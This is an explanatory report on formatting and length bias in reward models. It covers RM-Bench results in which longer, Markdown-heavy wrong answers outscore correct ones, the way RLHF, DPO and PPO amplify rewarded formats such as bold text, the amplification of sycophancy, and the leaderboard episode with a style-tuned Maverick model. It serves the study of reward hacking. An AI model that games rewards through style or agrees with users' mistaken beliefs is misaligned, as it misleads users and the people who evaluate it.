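- Bold text added 0.39 points to the reward model's scores, over six times what voters gave for 27 extra bold passages.
- Emoji cost 2.20 points, a dislike that only about 1% of users would share under Fradkin and colleagues' estimates.

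The comparison isn't exact. Language models added the emoji to the answers that Skywork-V2-8B scored, perhaps in larger numbers or odder places than in the answers voters saw. The first few bold phrases may also matter more to readers than the next twenty. Still, these differences would have to be large to explain the emoji gap, which runs in the opposite direction from the usual complaint that reward models favour emoji too much.

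More generally, voting data can show that people favour answers with some feature without showing that they like the feature itself. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of the company's own comparison site favoured answers with more Markdown, but also answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may associate a longer wait with more careful work, or that the analysis may have missed some other difference between the answers. Similar explanations could apply to the preference for Markdown.

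### Is a shared preference a bias?

On one view, a reward model makes no mistake when it rewards something its users like. Bharadwaj and colleagues apply this standard when they say that a model's skew should be close to the human skew. By that standard, the four reward models had nothing to correct on structure. When the researchers retrained them to disfavour it, the models disagreed with people slightly more, though chance could explain the increase.

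Formatting may also help make an answer good. Zilinskas and colleagues found that higher-rated chatbots on the French site used more bold text, lists and headers, with a correlation of 0.60. Adjusting the ranking for formatting changed its correlation with one broad index of ability from 0.717 to 0.703, well within the margin of error. If formatting merely distorted the votes, the adjustment should have brought the ranking closer to independent tests of ability.

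The opposing position is that matching people's average preference isn't enough, because some prompts call for prose. Suppose three-quarters of prompts are how-to questions and the rest are personal letters, and that people prefer a list for 90% of the questions and 10% of the letters. Overall, they prefer a list 70% of the time. A reward model that adds 0.85 points for a list on every prompt would match that average, but it would also favour lists in letters, where people prefer prose 90% of the time.

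The link between bold text and votes varies by task. On the French site, a response with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 39% higher odds of winning when users wanted advice and 27% higher odds when they wanted an explanation. For translations the odds were 12% lower, but that estimate is too uncertain to show that users disliked bold text. Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. With length and language held constant, its advantage was 15.8% after a single user message and 3.1% after several. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that users who continue a conversation may differ from those who don't.

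How far this objection applies depends on whether a reward model adjusts to the prompt. Skywork-V2-8B does to some extent, since it rewards lists mainly in how-to guides. Most of Soumik's judges also adjusted, preferring Markdown strongly for maths and factual questions but only weakly, if at all, for creative writing.

Reward models do much worse on pairs selected because the voter went against the usual pattern. On the 1,000 Arena pairs where the voter chose the shorter answer over one with at least as much Markdown, Liu and colleagues found that five reward models agreed with the voter only 32.8% of the time on average, with a range of 20.3% to 50.7%. This shows that the models often disagree with voters whose choices differ from the average. It doesn't prove that they overvalue length or formatting, because a model that had learned the average voter's preference for long answers would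 also score below 50% on these pairs.

Better training could fix some but not all of these failures. A reward model can learn from the prompt that a person wants bold text in a recipe and none in a letter. But if two people want different things from the same prompt, a model that sees only the prompt and the answer has to give that answer the same score for both. Fradkin and colleagues can't tell how much of the variation comes from differences between prompts and how much from differences between people, because their analysis treats every vote as if it came from a different person.

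## Can formatting and length outweigh a wrong answer?

Many reward models score a wrong answer above a correct one if the wrong answer is longer and more heavily formatted. Length and detail seem to matter much more than Markdown. In the one published breakdown, adding Markdown to the wrong answer changed the outcome for about one chat prompt in six. The best recent reward model picks the correct answer in 93.5% of cases where the wrong answer is longer and more heavily formatted.

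### How RM-Bench works

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, tested nearly 40 reward models on prompts about general knowledge, code, maths and safety. Each prompt has a correct and a wrong answer:

- For general knowledge, which the benchmark calls chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted a factual error. People checked both versions.
- For code and maths, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times. Automatic tests and known solutions identified one correct answer and one wrong one.
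- For safety, the correct answer to a dangerous request is a refusal. The correct answer to a harmless request that merely sounds dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, is a helpful reply.

These answers are detailed and use Markdown. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a plain version, then summarised that to make a short one. Each prompt therefore has three correct answers and three wrong ones, which gives nine pairings. *AdaJudge* (2026), which tests a newer reward model on the benchmark, reports that the benchmark has about 1,330 prompts.

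The nine pairings form three splits of three pairings each:

- **Easy:** the correct answer has the richer style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong answer has the richer style.

Detailed text counts as richer in style than short text, and Markdown as richer than plain text. A reward model that always chose the richer style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. One that always chose the plainer style would get the opposite scores, so a high Hard score shows resistance to style only if the Easy score is also high. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a DPO model, scored 69.4% on Hard, well above every conventional reward model in the original test. But it scored only 57.5% on Easy, so it probably favours plainer answers.

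RM-Bench tests headings, lists and bold text together as a single Markdown style, so it can't show which of them matters most. It doesn't test emoji.

### Markdown and length in the nine pairings

Both answers are detailed in only one of the three Hard pairings, which compares plain text with Markdown. In the other two, the correct answer is short and the wrong one is detailed. Liu and colleagues published all nine results for one reward model, FsfairX, on the chat prompts. Each cell below shows the share of prompts for which FsfairX scored the correct answer higher.

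| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed, plain | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: short | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Correct: detailed, plain | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Correct: detailed, Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

In the three Hard pairings, which are above the diagonal, FsfairX picks the correct answer 18.6% of the time on average. The average is this low mainly because of the two pairings with a short correct answer. When the wrong answer is detailed plain text, FsfairX picks the short correct answer only 3.8% of the time.

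FsfairX chose the correct answer for 66.1% of prompts when both detailed answers were plain, but for only 49.7% when the wrong one had Markdown. These percentages match a set of 183 prompts, so the number of correct choices fell from 121 to 91. Adding Markdown to the correct answer instead raised it to 147.

We can roughly compare these effects on one scale if we assume that the score differences in every pairing follow bell curves with the same spread. Being correct then raises an answer's score by about 0.42 standard deviations when both answers are detailed, and Markdown raises it by about 0.43. Being detailed instead of short raises it by about 2.2, or five times as much as either.

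On these prompts, Markdown roughly cancels the advantage of being correct. That advantage is already small because FsfairX often misses a single error in a long answer. It does better when both answers are short, at 83.6%, perhaps because a summary has less text around the error.

Even the Markdown pairing doesn't fully separate formatting from length. In the benchmark's chat section, correct plain answers average 351 tokens and wrong Markdown answers average 489, or 39% more. Some of the extra tokens are Markdown symbols, but some are extra content. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct Markdown answer describes the sealed box, the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter and the poison. The plain version mentions none of them, although GPT-4o was told to leave the content unchanged.

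The code prompts would allow a cleaner comparison than the maths prompts because their correct Markdown and plain answers are closer in length. They average 664 and 628 tokens in code, compared with 720 and 500 in maths.

Short correct chat answers average 40 tokens, and detailed wrong ones about 400. Some readers might reasonably prefer a full explanation with one mistake to a single correct sentence, so a preference for the longer answer isn't always a preference for length itself. This explanation is weaker for maths, where the wrong answer reaches the wrong result.

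### Correcting for length alone

Another way to separate the two effects is to adjust the scores for length but not formatting. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida tried two such corrections from earlier work. The first subtracts 0.001 points per character, so 1,000 extra characters lower an answer's score by one point. The second uses answers of similar length to estimate how the score typically changes with length, then subtracts that estimate.

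| FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated effect of length removed | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Removing the estimated effect of length raises Hard accuracy by 30 points, which suggests that length accounts for much of the style effect. But it also cuts Easy accuracy by 29 points, leaving it well below Hard accuracy, so the correction goes too far and the adjusted scores favour the plainer answers.

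The same correction worked more evenly on GRM, a smaller reward model with 2 billion parameters. GRM originally scored 86.7% on Easy and 45.7% on Hard. After the correction, it scored 69.5% on Easy, 70.2% on Normal and 67.0% on Hard. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 41 to 2.5 percentage points without any adjustment for formatting.

GRM may still favour Markdown despite this result. The Markdown answers in RM-Bench are usually the longest, so correcting for length also lowers their scores and can hide a separate preference for Markdown. Separating the two effects would require plain and Markdown answers of equal length.

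Shinoda and colleagues also divided part of RewardBench, the older benchmark, by whether the better or worse answer in each pair had more bold text. FsfairX picked the better answer 94% of the time when that answer had more bold, and 66.7% of the time when it had less. The second figure is nearly useless because that group seems to contain only three pairs. Every result in it, for all the models and corrections tested, is either 66.67% or 100%.

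### Hard scores from 2024 to 2026

The table lists unmodified reward models by year of release.

| Reward model | Year | Easy | Normal | Hard | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 2024 | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | Shinoda and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% | Sun and colleagues |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 2024 | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% | Sun and colleagues |
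| INF-ORM-70B | 2024 | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% | Shinoda and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 2025 | 90.7% | 75.8% | 43.8% | Sun and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 2025 | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 2025 | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 2025 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
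| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, 40M | 2025 | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | *Skywork-Reward-V2* |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on older Skywork data | 2026 | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | Wang and colleagues |

A model that scores below 50% on Hard chose the wrong answer more often than it would have by guessing. Tulu-3-8B-RM chose the wrong answer in about two-thirds of cases, although it was right 73.8% of the time when the styles matched. INF-ORM-70B is far larger than the other models from 2024, yet its Hard score is only slightly better than chance.

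Small differences between rows mean little, because research groups report different results for the same model. Liu and colleagues measured 43.3% for FsfairX on Hard, 6.5 points below the figure in the table. OffsetBias-RM scored 50.2% in their test and 56.9% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

The averaging method may explain part of the difference for FsfairX. RM-Bench gives its four subject areas equal weight, which produced an overall score of 67.0% in the original test. Weighting them by number of prompts would raise this to about 70%, because safety prompts are a third of the benchmark and FsfairX does well on them. That is closer to the 71.3% that Shinoda and colleagues report.

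Safety results also raise overall Hard scores above those in the other domains. In the original test, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 46.6% on Hard overall, but 33.9% on chat, 28.4% on maths and 30.7% on code. Its safety score must therefore have been about 93%. A refusal differs so much from a set of dangerous instructions that style is unlikely to determine which scores higher.

### The data behind the newer models

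The clearest evidence that training data matters comes from a group of reward models in the original test, all built on the same 13-billion-parameter model with about 60,000 preference pairs each. The one trained on Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 scored 15.5% on Hard and 54.2% on Normal. The one trained on HH-RLHF, an older collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, scored 49.7% on Hard and 61.4% on Normal. The Arena-trained model had learned little about which answer was correct but strongly favoured the richer style.

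The data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* began as 40 million preference pairs from public collections. The developers selected and relabelled them in two stages:

1. Human annotators checked a small set of pairs, using search engines for factual claims and running code to see whether it worked. Language models then labelled similar pairs, with the human decisions as examples. Over eight rounds, the developers looked for new pairs resembling those that their current reward model got wrong. This stage produced about a million pairs.
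2. The resulting reward model, a second one trained only on human-checked pairs and a group of language models filtered the remaining millions.

The final training set had 26 million pairs. The version marked "40M" in the table also used many of the rejected pairs with their labels reversed, on the assumption that the original labels were wrong.

The annotators' research seems to have helped. In an experiment on the first round, the starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. Adding pairs that annotators had judged from the text alone raised the average to 71.4, while adding pairs they had checked with the full procedure raised it to 74.2. In a separate experiment, adding 12 million pairs without this selection did not improve on the starting model. These averages cover more than resistance to style, but annotators who look up the facts should be less likely to prefer a wrong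 answer because it is well presented.

The second version of the older Skywork reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 74.2% on Normal and 49.3% on Hard. Its V2 successor, built on the same base model, scored 95.0% and 86.5%. The new model is much better at recognising the correct answer when styles match, and its accuracy falls much less when the wrong answer has the richer style (8.5 points, compared with 24.9).

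The new data didn't have the same effect on every model. The 0.6B version loses 23 points between Normal and Hard, nearly as many as the 26 FsfairX loses. Two V2 models of similar size, built on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, were trained on the same 26 million pairs but differ by more than 16 points on Hard, so the starting model evidently matters too.

The problem also persists in newly trained models. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B reward model on the older Skywork data, and it averaged 42.4% on Hard over five training runs. They still describe the V2 series as the state of the art in resisting length and formatting.

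### Cases where style changed the ranking

Individual examples show how small a correct answer's advantage can be. In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, a user asks why leaves change colour in autumn. The correct answer briefly explains that the green pigment fades and reveals other colours. The wrong answer opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs and puts key phrases in bold, including part of a claim about an invented "autumn hormone".

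In the near-tie described earlier, FsfairX scored the false answer about 0.016 points above the correct one. The main failure is that it gave the correct answer no clear advantage. The example can't show how much the bold text contributed, since the answers also differ in length, tone and layout.

Liu and colleagues give a shorter example that contains no Markdown. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat at 4.48 and a version that incorrectly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement" at 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect version raised its score by 0.19 to 4.66, above the correct sentence.

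Zhang and colleagues give two cases in which formatting reversed a ranking by GPT-4, though neither involves a wrong answer. In one, a user asks how long a 60-metre building's shadow is when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers correctly give about 148.5 metres. GPT-4 preferred the one with more formal mathematical notation until the researchers added bold text to the other.

In the second case, the question is what the last word spoken at the end of the world will be, and who will say it. GPT-4 first preferred an answer that drew on religion, literature and philosophy, but switched to the other answer once that one had bold text and a list.

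Zhang and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such reversals happen. The shadow example is also a weak case of style outweighing substance, because both answers reach the same result by the same method, and the formal notation that initially put one ahead is partly presentation.

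## How readily do trained policies adopt the rewarded formats?

Policies quickly adopt a rewarded format when developers train them on a reward model's judgements of the policies' own answers. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the share of answers with bold text rose from 0.37% to 27%. Two other policies, whose developers used ordinary preference data without deliberately biased pairs, reached 7.85% and 41.5%. Selecting the best of 256 answers had a much smaller effect. None of these experiments measured emoji use.

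### From a reward margin to a share of answers

Developers usually want a policy to earn high rewards without moving too far from the model it started as. They measure the distance with the KL divergence. To compute it, they compare how likely the trained policy and the starting model are to give each answer, take the logarithm of that ratio, and average it over the policy's answers. Training then maximises:

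average reward − k × KL divergence

Here k is the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution. For each possible answer y with reward r(y):

P(y after training) = P(y before training) × e^(r(y)/k) / Z

Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. If two versions of an answer differ only in bold text, and the bold one scores m points higher, the ratio between their probabilities grows by a factor of e^(m/k). If bold text adds m points to every answer, and answers with and without it are otherwise equally good, the same factor applies to the overall odds of using bold text:

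odds after training = odds before training × e^(m/k)

Zhang and colleagues set k to 0.1 for DPO. Their starting model used bold text in 0.37% of its answers, which is odds of about 0.0037. A margin of 0.32 multiplies those odds by e^3.2, or about 25, which raises the share of answers with bold text to about 8%. A margin of 0.64 multiplies the original odds by about 600 and raises the share to 69%.

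The two margins would perfectly fit labels that favour the formatted answer 58% and 65.5% of the time, respectively. The table applies the formula to these rates and to two other label preference rates, one for bold text and one for lists. The same model used lists in 26.96% of its answers.

| Label preference rate | Margin that fits it | Odds multiplied by | Bold text, from 0.37% | Lists, from 26.96% |
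|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.12 | 3.3 | 1.2% | 55% |
| 58% | 0.32 | 25 | 8% | 90% |
| 65.5% | 0.64 | 600 | 69% | 99.5% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.1 million | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A reward model can match its labels exactly and still change the policy greatly. The margin predicts which of two answers a labeller would choose, not how often a policy should write each kind. The penalty strength, k, largely determines that frequency. If labellers preferred the formatted answer in *a* discordant pairs and the plain one in *b*, the fitted margin is ln(a/b), and training multiplies the odds that the policy uses the format by (a/b)^(1/k). With k = 1, a 58:42 preference would multiply the odds by only 1.4 and raise bold text from 0.37% to 0.51%. With k = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power. As k approaches zero, the policy uses the format every time it can, however slight the preference.

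### Where the formula can go wrong

The starting rate of 0.37% is uncertain because it probably comes from only three bold answers. It matches 3 answers out of the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, and 26.96% matches 217, so both figures probably come from those prompts. The true starting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08% to 1.1%. For a margin of 0.64, the predicted share could then be anywhere from 32% to 87%, instead of 69%.

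The formula also treats every prompt alike. Suppose the starting model used bold text in 37% of its answers to one prompt in a hundred, and never for the other 99. Its average would still be 0.37%, but no margin could raise the share above 1%, because multiplying odds of zero leaves them at zero. Real language models rarely give bold text a probability of exactly zero, and what they learn from one prompt carries over to others, so this limit is less strict in practice.

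Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a more general result. Their subject is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the mathematics covers any trait that an answer either has or lacks. On a given prompt, training multiplies the odds of the trait by:

(average of e^(r/k) among answers with the trait) / (average of e^(r/k) among answers without it)

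When the trait adds m points to every answer and changes nothing else, this reduces to e^(m/k). Otherwise the result can be quite different, because the exponential gives the highest-scoring answers far more weight than the rest. A few formatted answers with very high scores could make a format more common even if formatted answers score slightly lower on average.

The ratio depends on which answers score highly, whatever the reason, so a format can become more common even if the reward model doesn't favour the format itself. For example, training with a reward model that ignores bold text would still make bold text more common if the starting model's higher-scoring answers happened to contain more of it.

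A policy trained on Skywork-V2-8B could change how often it uses lists even though the model's average margin for them was close to zero on a broad mix of prompts. If a list added 0.5 points on half of all prompts and subtracted 0.5 on the other half, the average margin would be zero. With k = 0.1 and a starting share of 27% on every prompt, training would still raise lists to 98% on the first half and almost eliminate them on the second. The overall share would rise from 27% to 49%. This would be an improvement if the first half were the prompts that suit lists.

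Shapira and colleagues checked the direction of the effect but not its size. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

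Finally, the formula assumes that training reaches the best possible policy. Real training stops long before that, so the length of a run can matter as much as the penalty.

### Choosing the best of 256 answers

Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy, so it shows how a reward model ranks answers the policy already writes. Zhang and colleagues drew up to 256 answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's released chat model, for the AlpacaEval prompts and about 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then used each of four reward models to select from these answers: the one trained on filtered data, and three trained with added pairs that favoured bold text, lists or both.

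With the reward model that had learned to favour both bold text and lists, the share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% at n = 1 to 51.9% at n = 256, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

These increases are small for a reward model that scored the bold version higher in 83% of minimal pairs and the list version higher in 80%. Bold text probably does not dominate the score. If it did, the highest-scoring answer would contain bold text whenever any of the 256 candidates did, and a final share of 51.9% would mean that about 48% of prompts produced no bold text in 256 attempts. That is unlikely for a model that uses bold text so often. Even on a prompt where only 1% of answers contained it, at least one of the 256 would do so 92% of the time.

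If scores on each prompt follow a bell curve and every prompt has the same 42.8% chance of a bold answer, the observed rise would mean, as a rough estimate, that bold text adds only about 0.13 standard deviations to an answer's score. Content, length and everything else that varies among 256 answers would matter much more. Bold answers could still win most minimal pairs with such a small advantage.

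The true effect is probably larger than 0.13, because prompts differ in how often they produce bold text. If a third of prompts always produced it, 47% never did and the remaining 20% did half the time, 43% of responses would contain bold text at the start. Even a reward model that always chose bold text could raise that share only to 53%. Zhang and colleagues don't report the share for each prompt, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

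Both formats also became more common under the reward model trained on filtered data, although it barely preferred lists in minimal pairs (a 51% win rate). This is probably because answers with lists tend to be longer or more thorough. Some of the increase under the other three reward models presumably has the same cause.

### DPO and PPO

Training had larger effects. Zhang and colleagues first used offline DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The policy wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and the policy was trained on those pairs. The researchers trained one policy with each of the four reward models. All four policies used bold text and lists more often than the starting model, including the one whose reward model was trained only on filtered data.

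Llama-3-8B-Instruct already formats heavily, which leaves less room for an increase. For the main comparison they therefore began with a version of Llama 3 8B that had learned only by imitating example answers. They used the reward model trained with about 500 added bold pairs and 1,000 added list pairs, and compared three methods on the same 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts:

- **Offline DPO** used all the prompts at once, with answers from the starting model.
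- **Iterative DPO** used 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. The latest policy wrote the answers for the next round.
- **PPO** scored the policy's new answers throughout training.

| Policy | Bold text | Lists | Odds of bold text multiplied by | Odds of lists multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 26.96% | | |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 12 | 2.2 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 99 | 3.4 |
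| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 79 | 2.4 |

Offline DPO seems to have affected lists more than bold text when measured in percentage points, with rises of 18 and 4 points respectively. The reverse is true of the odds, which rose about 12-fold for bold text and roughly doubled for lists. For all three methods, the factor by which the odds of bold text rose depends on the uncertain starting rate, but the differences between the methods don't.

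The reward model favoured lists and bold text almost equally often in minimal pairs, so its win rates don't explain why the odds of bold text grew so much more than the odds of a list. The starting model may have already used lists for most of the prompts they suited, such as requests for several ideas. A policy asked for a one-line translation has little to put in a list, but it can still put a word in bold.

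The results can't be converted directly into reward margins, because DPO trains only on which of the five answers ranked first and which ranked last, not on their scores. The effect on the policy therefore depends on the size of the margin relative to the spread of scores, as in best-of-n sampling.

Longer answers may also account for part of the increase, because they have more room for lists and bold phrases, even if neither raises the reward. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to iterative DPO that Zhang and colleagues largely followed, reports that its trained policy wrote significantly longer answers than the starting model, although the average correlation between length and reward in its reward model was only 0.06.

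The policies used more formatting as their benchmark results improved. Over the three rounds of iterative DPO, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the answers, rose from 10.2% to 33.06%. This win rate is adjusted for length but not for formatting, and GPT-4 Turbo tends to choose the version of an answer with bold text, so formatting could have contributed to the gain.

### Why methods that keep sampling go further

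Offline DPO can learn only from answers the starting model writes. If 0.37% of those answers contain bold text, five answers to each of 60,000 prompts would include about 1,100 with bold. Many of those would be neither the best nor the worst of their five, so DPO would not train on them.

Iterative DPO begins with even fewer, about 370 bold answers among the first 100,000. But Zhang and colleagues found that after one round the policy used about as much formatting as it did after all of offline DPO. If 4.2% of its answers contained bold text, the second round would have about 4,200 bold answers, more than ten times as many as the first. Each round gives the reward model more chances to favour the format and gives the next policy more examples to learn from. PPO has a similar feedback loop, with much less time between sampling and learning.

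Their version of iterative DPO also changed the penalty to compare each new policy with the previous round's policy instead of the original model. Under the ideal formula, the odds grow by a factor of e^(m/k) in every round, so three rounds have the same effect as dividing k by three.

If each round had multiplied the odds of bold text by 12, as offline DPO did, the final share would have been about 86%. It was 27%, so the later rounds added much less than the first. Further increases may get harder as bold text spreads from prompts that suit it to prompts that don't.

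Zhang and colleagues attribute the larger increases to online methods, which sample from the current policy. Their experiment doesn't isolate that cause, because the penalties also differed. Iterative DPO used a moving reference point, and PPO began with k = 0.01 instead of 0.1.

The two values of k aren't on the same scale, so a tenfold smaller k doesn't necessarily mean a tenfold weaker penalty. Zhang and colleagues mainly followed the PPO recipe in *OpenRLHF* (2024), which describes a free software package for this kind of training. That recipe rescales the rewards to keep training stable, so a margin of 0.32 in the reward model's points may become larger or smaller before PPO uses it. If a format added even 0.1 on the new scale, the ideal formula with k = 0.01 would multiply its odds by about 22,000. PPO multiplied the odds of bold text by only 79, so the run probably ended long before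 the penalty became the main limit.

### Two policies trained without added pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model to favour bold text and lists, and their policies predictably used more of both. They didn't run iterative DPO or PPO with the reward model trained on filtered data, which would have shown how much formatting increases without the added pairs.

Two policies from other projects help fill that gap. Zhang and colleagues measured them for reference and say that both started from the same lightly formatted model. Neither project added biased pairs.

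| Policy | Method | Reward model | Bold text | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | Iterative DPO | Apparently FsfairX | 41.5% | 48.74% |
| OpenRLHF | PPO | Apparently Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 7.85% | 57.44% |

The RLHFlow policy used bold text more often than any policy that Zhang and colleagues trained from the same starting model, even though they deliberately biased their reward models. Ordinary open preference data was evidently enough to raise its use of bold text from 0.37% to 41.5%.

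This policy comes from *RLHF Workflow*, which describes its reward model as a Bradley–Terry model trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a large mixture of open datasets. This description matches the FsfairX download page, sfairXC's *FsfairX LLaMA3 RM v0.1*, which names the same starting model and suggests using FsfairX for iterative DPO. In the minimal-pair test, FsfairX scored the version with bold text higher 95.5% of the time and the version with a list higher 68.5% of the time. The policy's odds of using bold text also grew more than its odds of using lists, by about 190-fold compared with about 2.6-fold.

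The jump to 41.5% is compatible with a reward model that accurately reflects a moderate preference for bold text, so it doesn't prove that FsfairX exaggerates its labels. With k = 0.1, which this project also used, the ideal formula would produce a 190-fold increase from a margin of about 0.53. That is within the range of margins that could fit FsfairX's labels for bold text, which ran from 0.32 to 1.32 depending on how many pairs had bold text in both answers. The comparison is rough because DPO learns from rankings instead of scores.

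The RLHFlow project also kept the original model as its reference point in all three rounds, so a large increase does not require a moving reference point. But the project drew 16 answers per prompt and paired the best with the worst, whereas Zhang and colleagues drew five. Drawing more answers widens the gap between best and worst and gives rare formats more chances to appear.

The other policy is probably a PPO-trained Llama 3 model that OpenRLHF published, because its learning rates and batch sizes match the ones that Zhang and colleagues copied. OpenRLHF did not use FsfairX as the reward model for it. According to OpenRLHF's *Llama 3 8b rm mixture*, developers trained the reward model it did use on a different combination of datasets, which included safety data. No win rates for bold text or lists are available for that reward model.

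Because the reward models also differed, the gap between 41.5% and 7.85% is weak evidence about DPO and PPO as methods. In Zhang and colleagues' own runs, which used the same reward model, the gap in bold text was only about four percentage points.

The OpenRLHF policy also shows that a policy can adopt one format much more than another. It used lists more often than any other policy in the comparison, but bold text much less often than the other policies trained with online methods. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.39%, about the same as that of the iterative DPO policy, which used more than three times as much bold text. A policy evidently doesn't need much bold text to do well when GPT-4 is the judge.

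### What to expect for emoji

Because Zhang and colleagues tracked only bold text and lists, the best guide to emoji use is the reward models' scores. FsfairX scored the version with emoji lower in 85% of minimal pairs, so the RLHFlow policy probably used fewer emoji after training.

Skywork-V2-8B allows a more definite prediction. On broad prompts, bold text raised its scores by 0.39 points and emoji lowered them by 2.20. With k = 0.1, the ideal formula would multiply the odds of bold text by about 50 and divide those of emoji by more than a billion. Real training would never change the odds that much, and margins vary from prompt to prompt, but a policy trained against this reward model should still use more bold text and very few emoji.

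Developers still train policies this way. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open recipe, uses reinforcement learning on the policy's own answers, scored by a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Qwen3 8B. It subtracts a length penalty, which should also discourage formatting that comes with longer answers. Its training curves track reward and answer length, so they can't be used to tell whether bold text became more common.

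### Formatting in released chat models

Meta's chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, used bold text in 42.8% of its answers before any selection in the best-of-n test, compared with 0.37% for the version trained from the same base model only on example answers. Meta's training included DPO and PPO, which may account for much of the difference. But Meta also used its own example answers, which could have contained plenty of bold text.

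Formatting has become more common on Chatbot Arena, but the measurements don't identify the cause. Emoji appeared in 11% of the answers from 2024 and 2025 that Fradkin, Si and Zervas analysed, up from less than 1% in the older LMSYS-Arena collection. Training against open reward models probably doesn't explain the rise, because several of the best-known ones penalise emoji. Companies use their own preference data, example answers and system prompts, any of which could favour emoji.

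Released models also differ in how much their rankings depend on style. When LMSYS adjusted the Arena leaderboard for length and formatting in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose. When Chen and colleagues also adjusted for emoji and tone in 2025, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose. These shifts suggest that developers' training choices produce quite different styles, even among models of similar ability.

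The most striking example is the experimental version of Maverick that Meta entered on the Arena leaderboard in April 2025, where it ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users soon noticed that the public release didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the leaderboard, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement of 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head contests and added the public version to the leaderboard.

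The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth place with style control switched on. Style control adjusted for length, headers, bold text and lists, but not emoji. The drop therefore shows that length and Markdown had helped its ranking, but not whether emoji had too.

The emoji probably did little to raise its ranking. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, emoji made almost no difference to votes once tone was held constant, but answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Training that rewarded enthusiasm could have made emoji more common as a side effect, just as selecting better answers made lists more common.

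Meta's two versions of Maverick show how much a developer can change a model's style after pretraining, but they aren't evidence that a reward model caused the experimental version's emoji. Establishing that would require knowing what Meta rewarded and comparing the experimental version with one trained the same way on rewards that ignored emoji.

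## What happens when the reliance on formatting is removed?

Researchers can bring a reward model's format win rates for bold text and lists close to 50% with almost no loss of accuracy in scoring content. Changing the training objective has worked best. Editing a reward model after training removes only part of its preference for richer style, and a badly matched edit can make the model less accurate. No correction tested so far targets emoji alone.

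### What a clean removal would look like

Most of these studies use RM-Bench, where the correct answer has the richer style on Easy, the same style on Normal and the plainer style on Hard. Suppose the correct answer's content gives it an average lead of c, richer style adds s, and everything else varies along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The accuracies are then:

Easy = Φ(c + s), Normal = Φ(c), Hard = Φ(c − s)

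Here Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. If a correction reduces s to zero and leaves c unchanged, all three accuracies equal the Normal accuracy.

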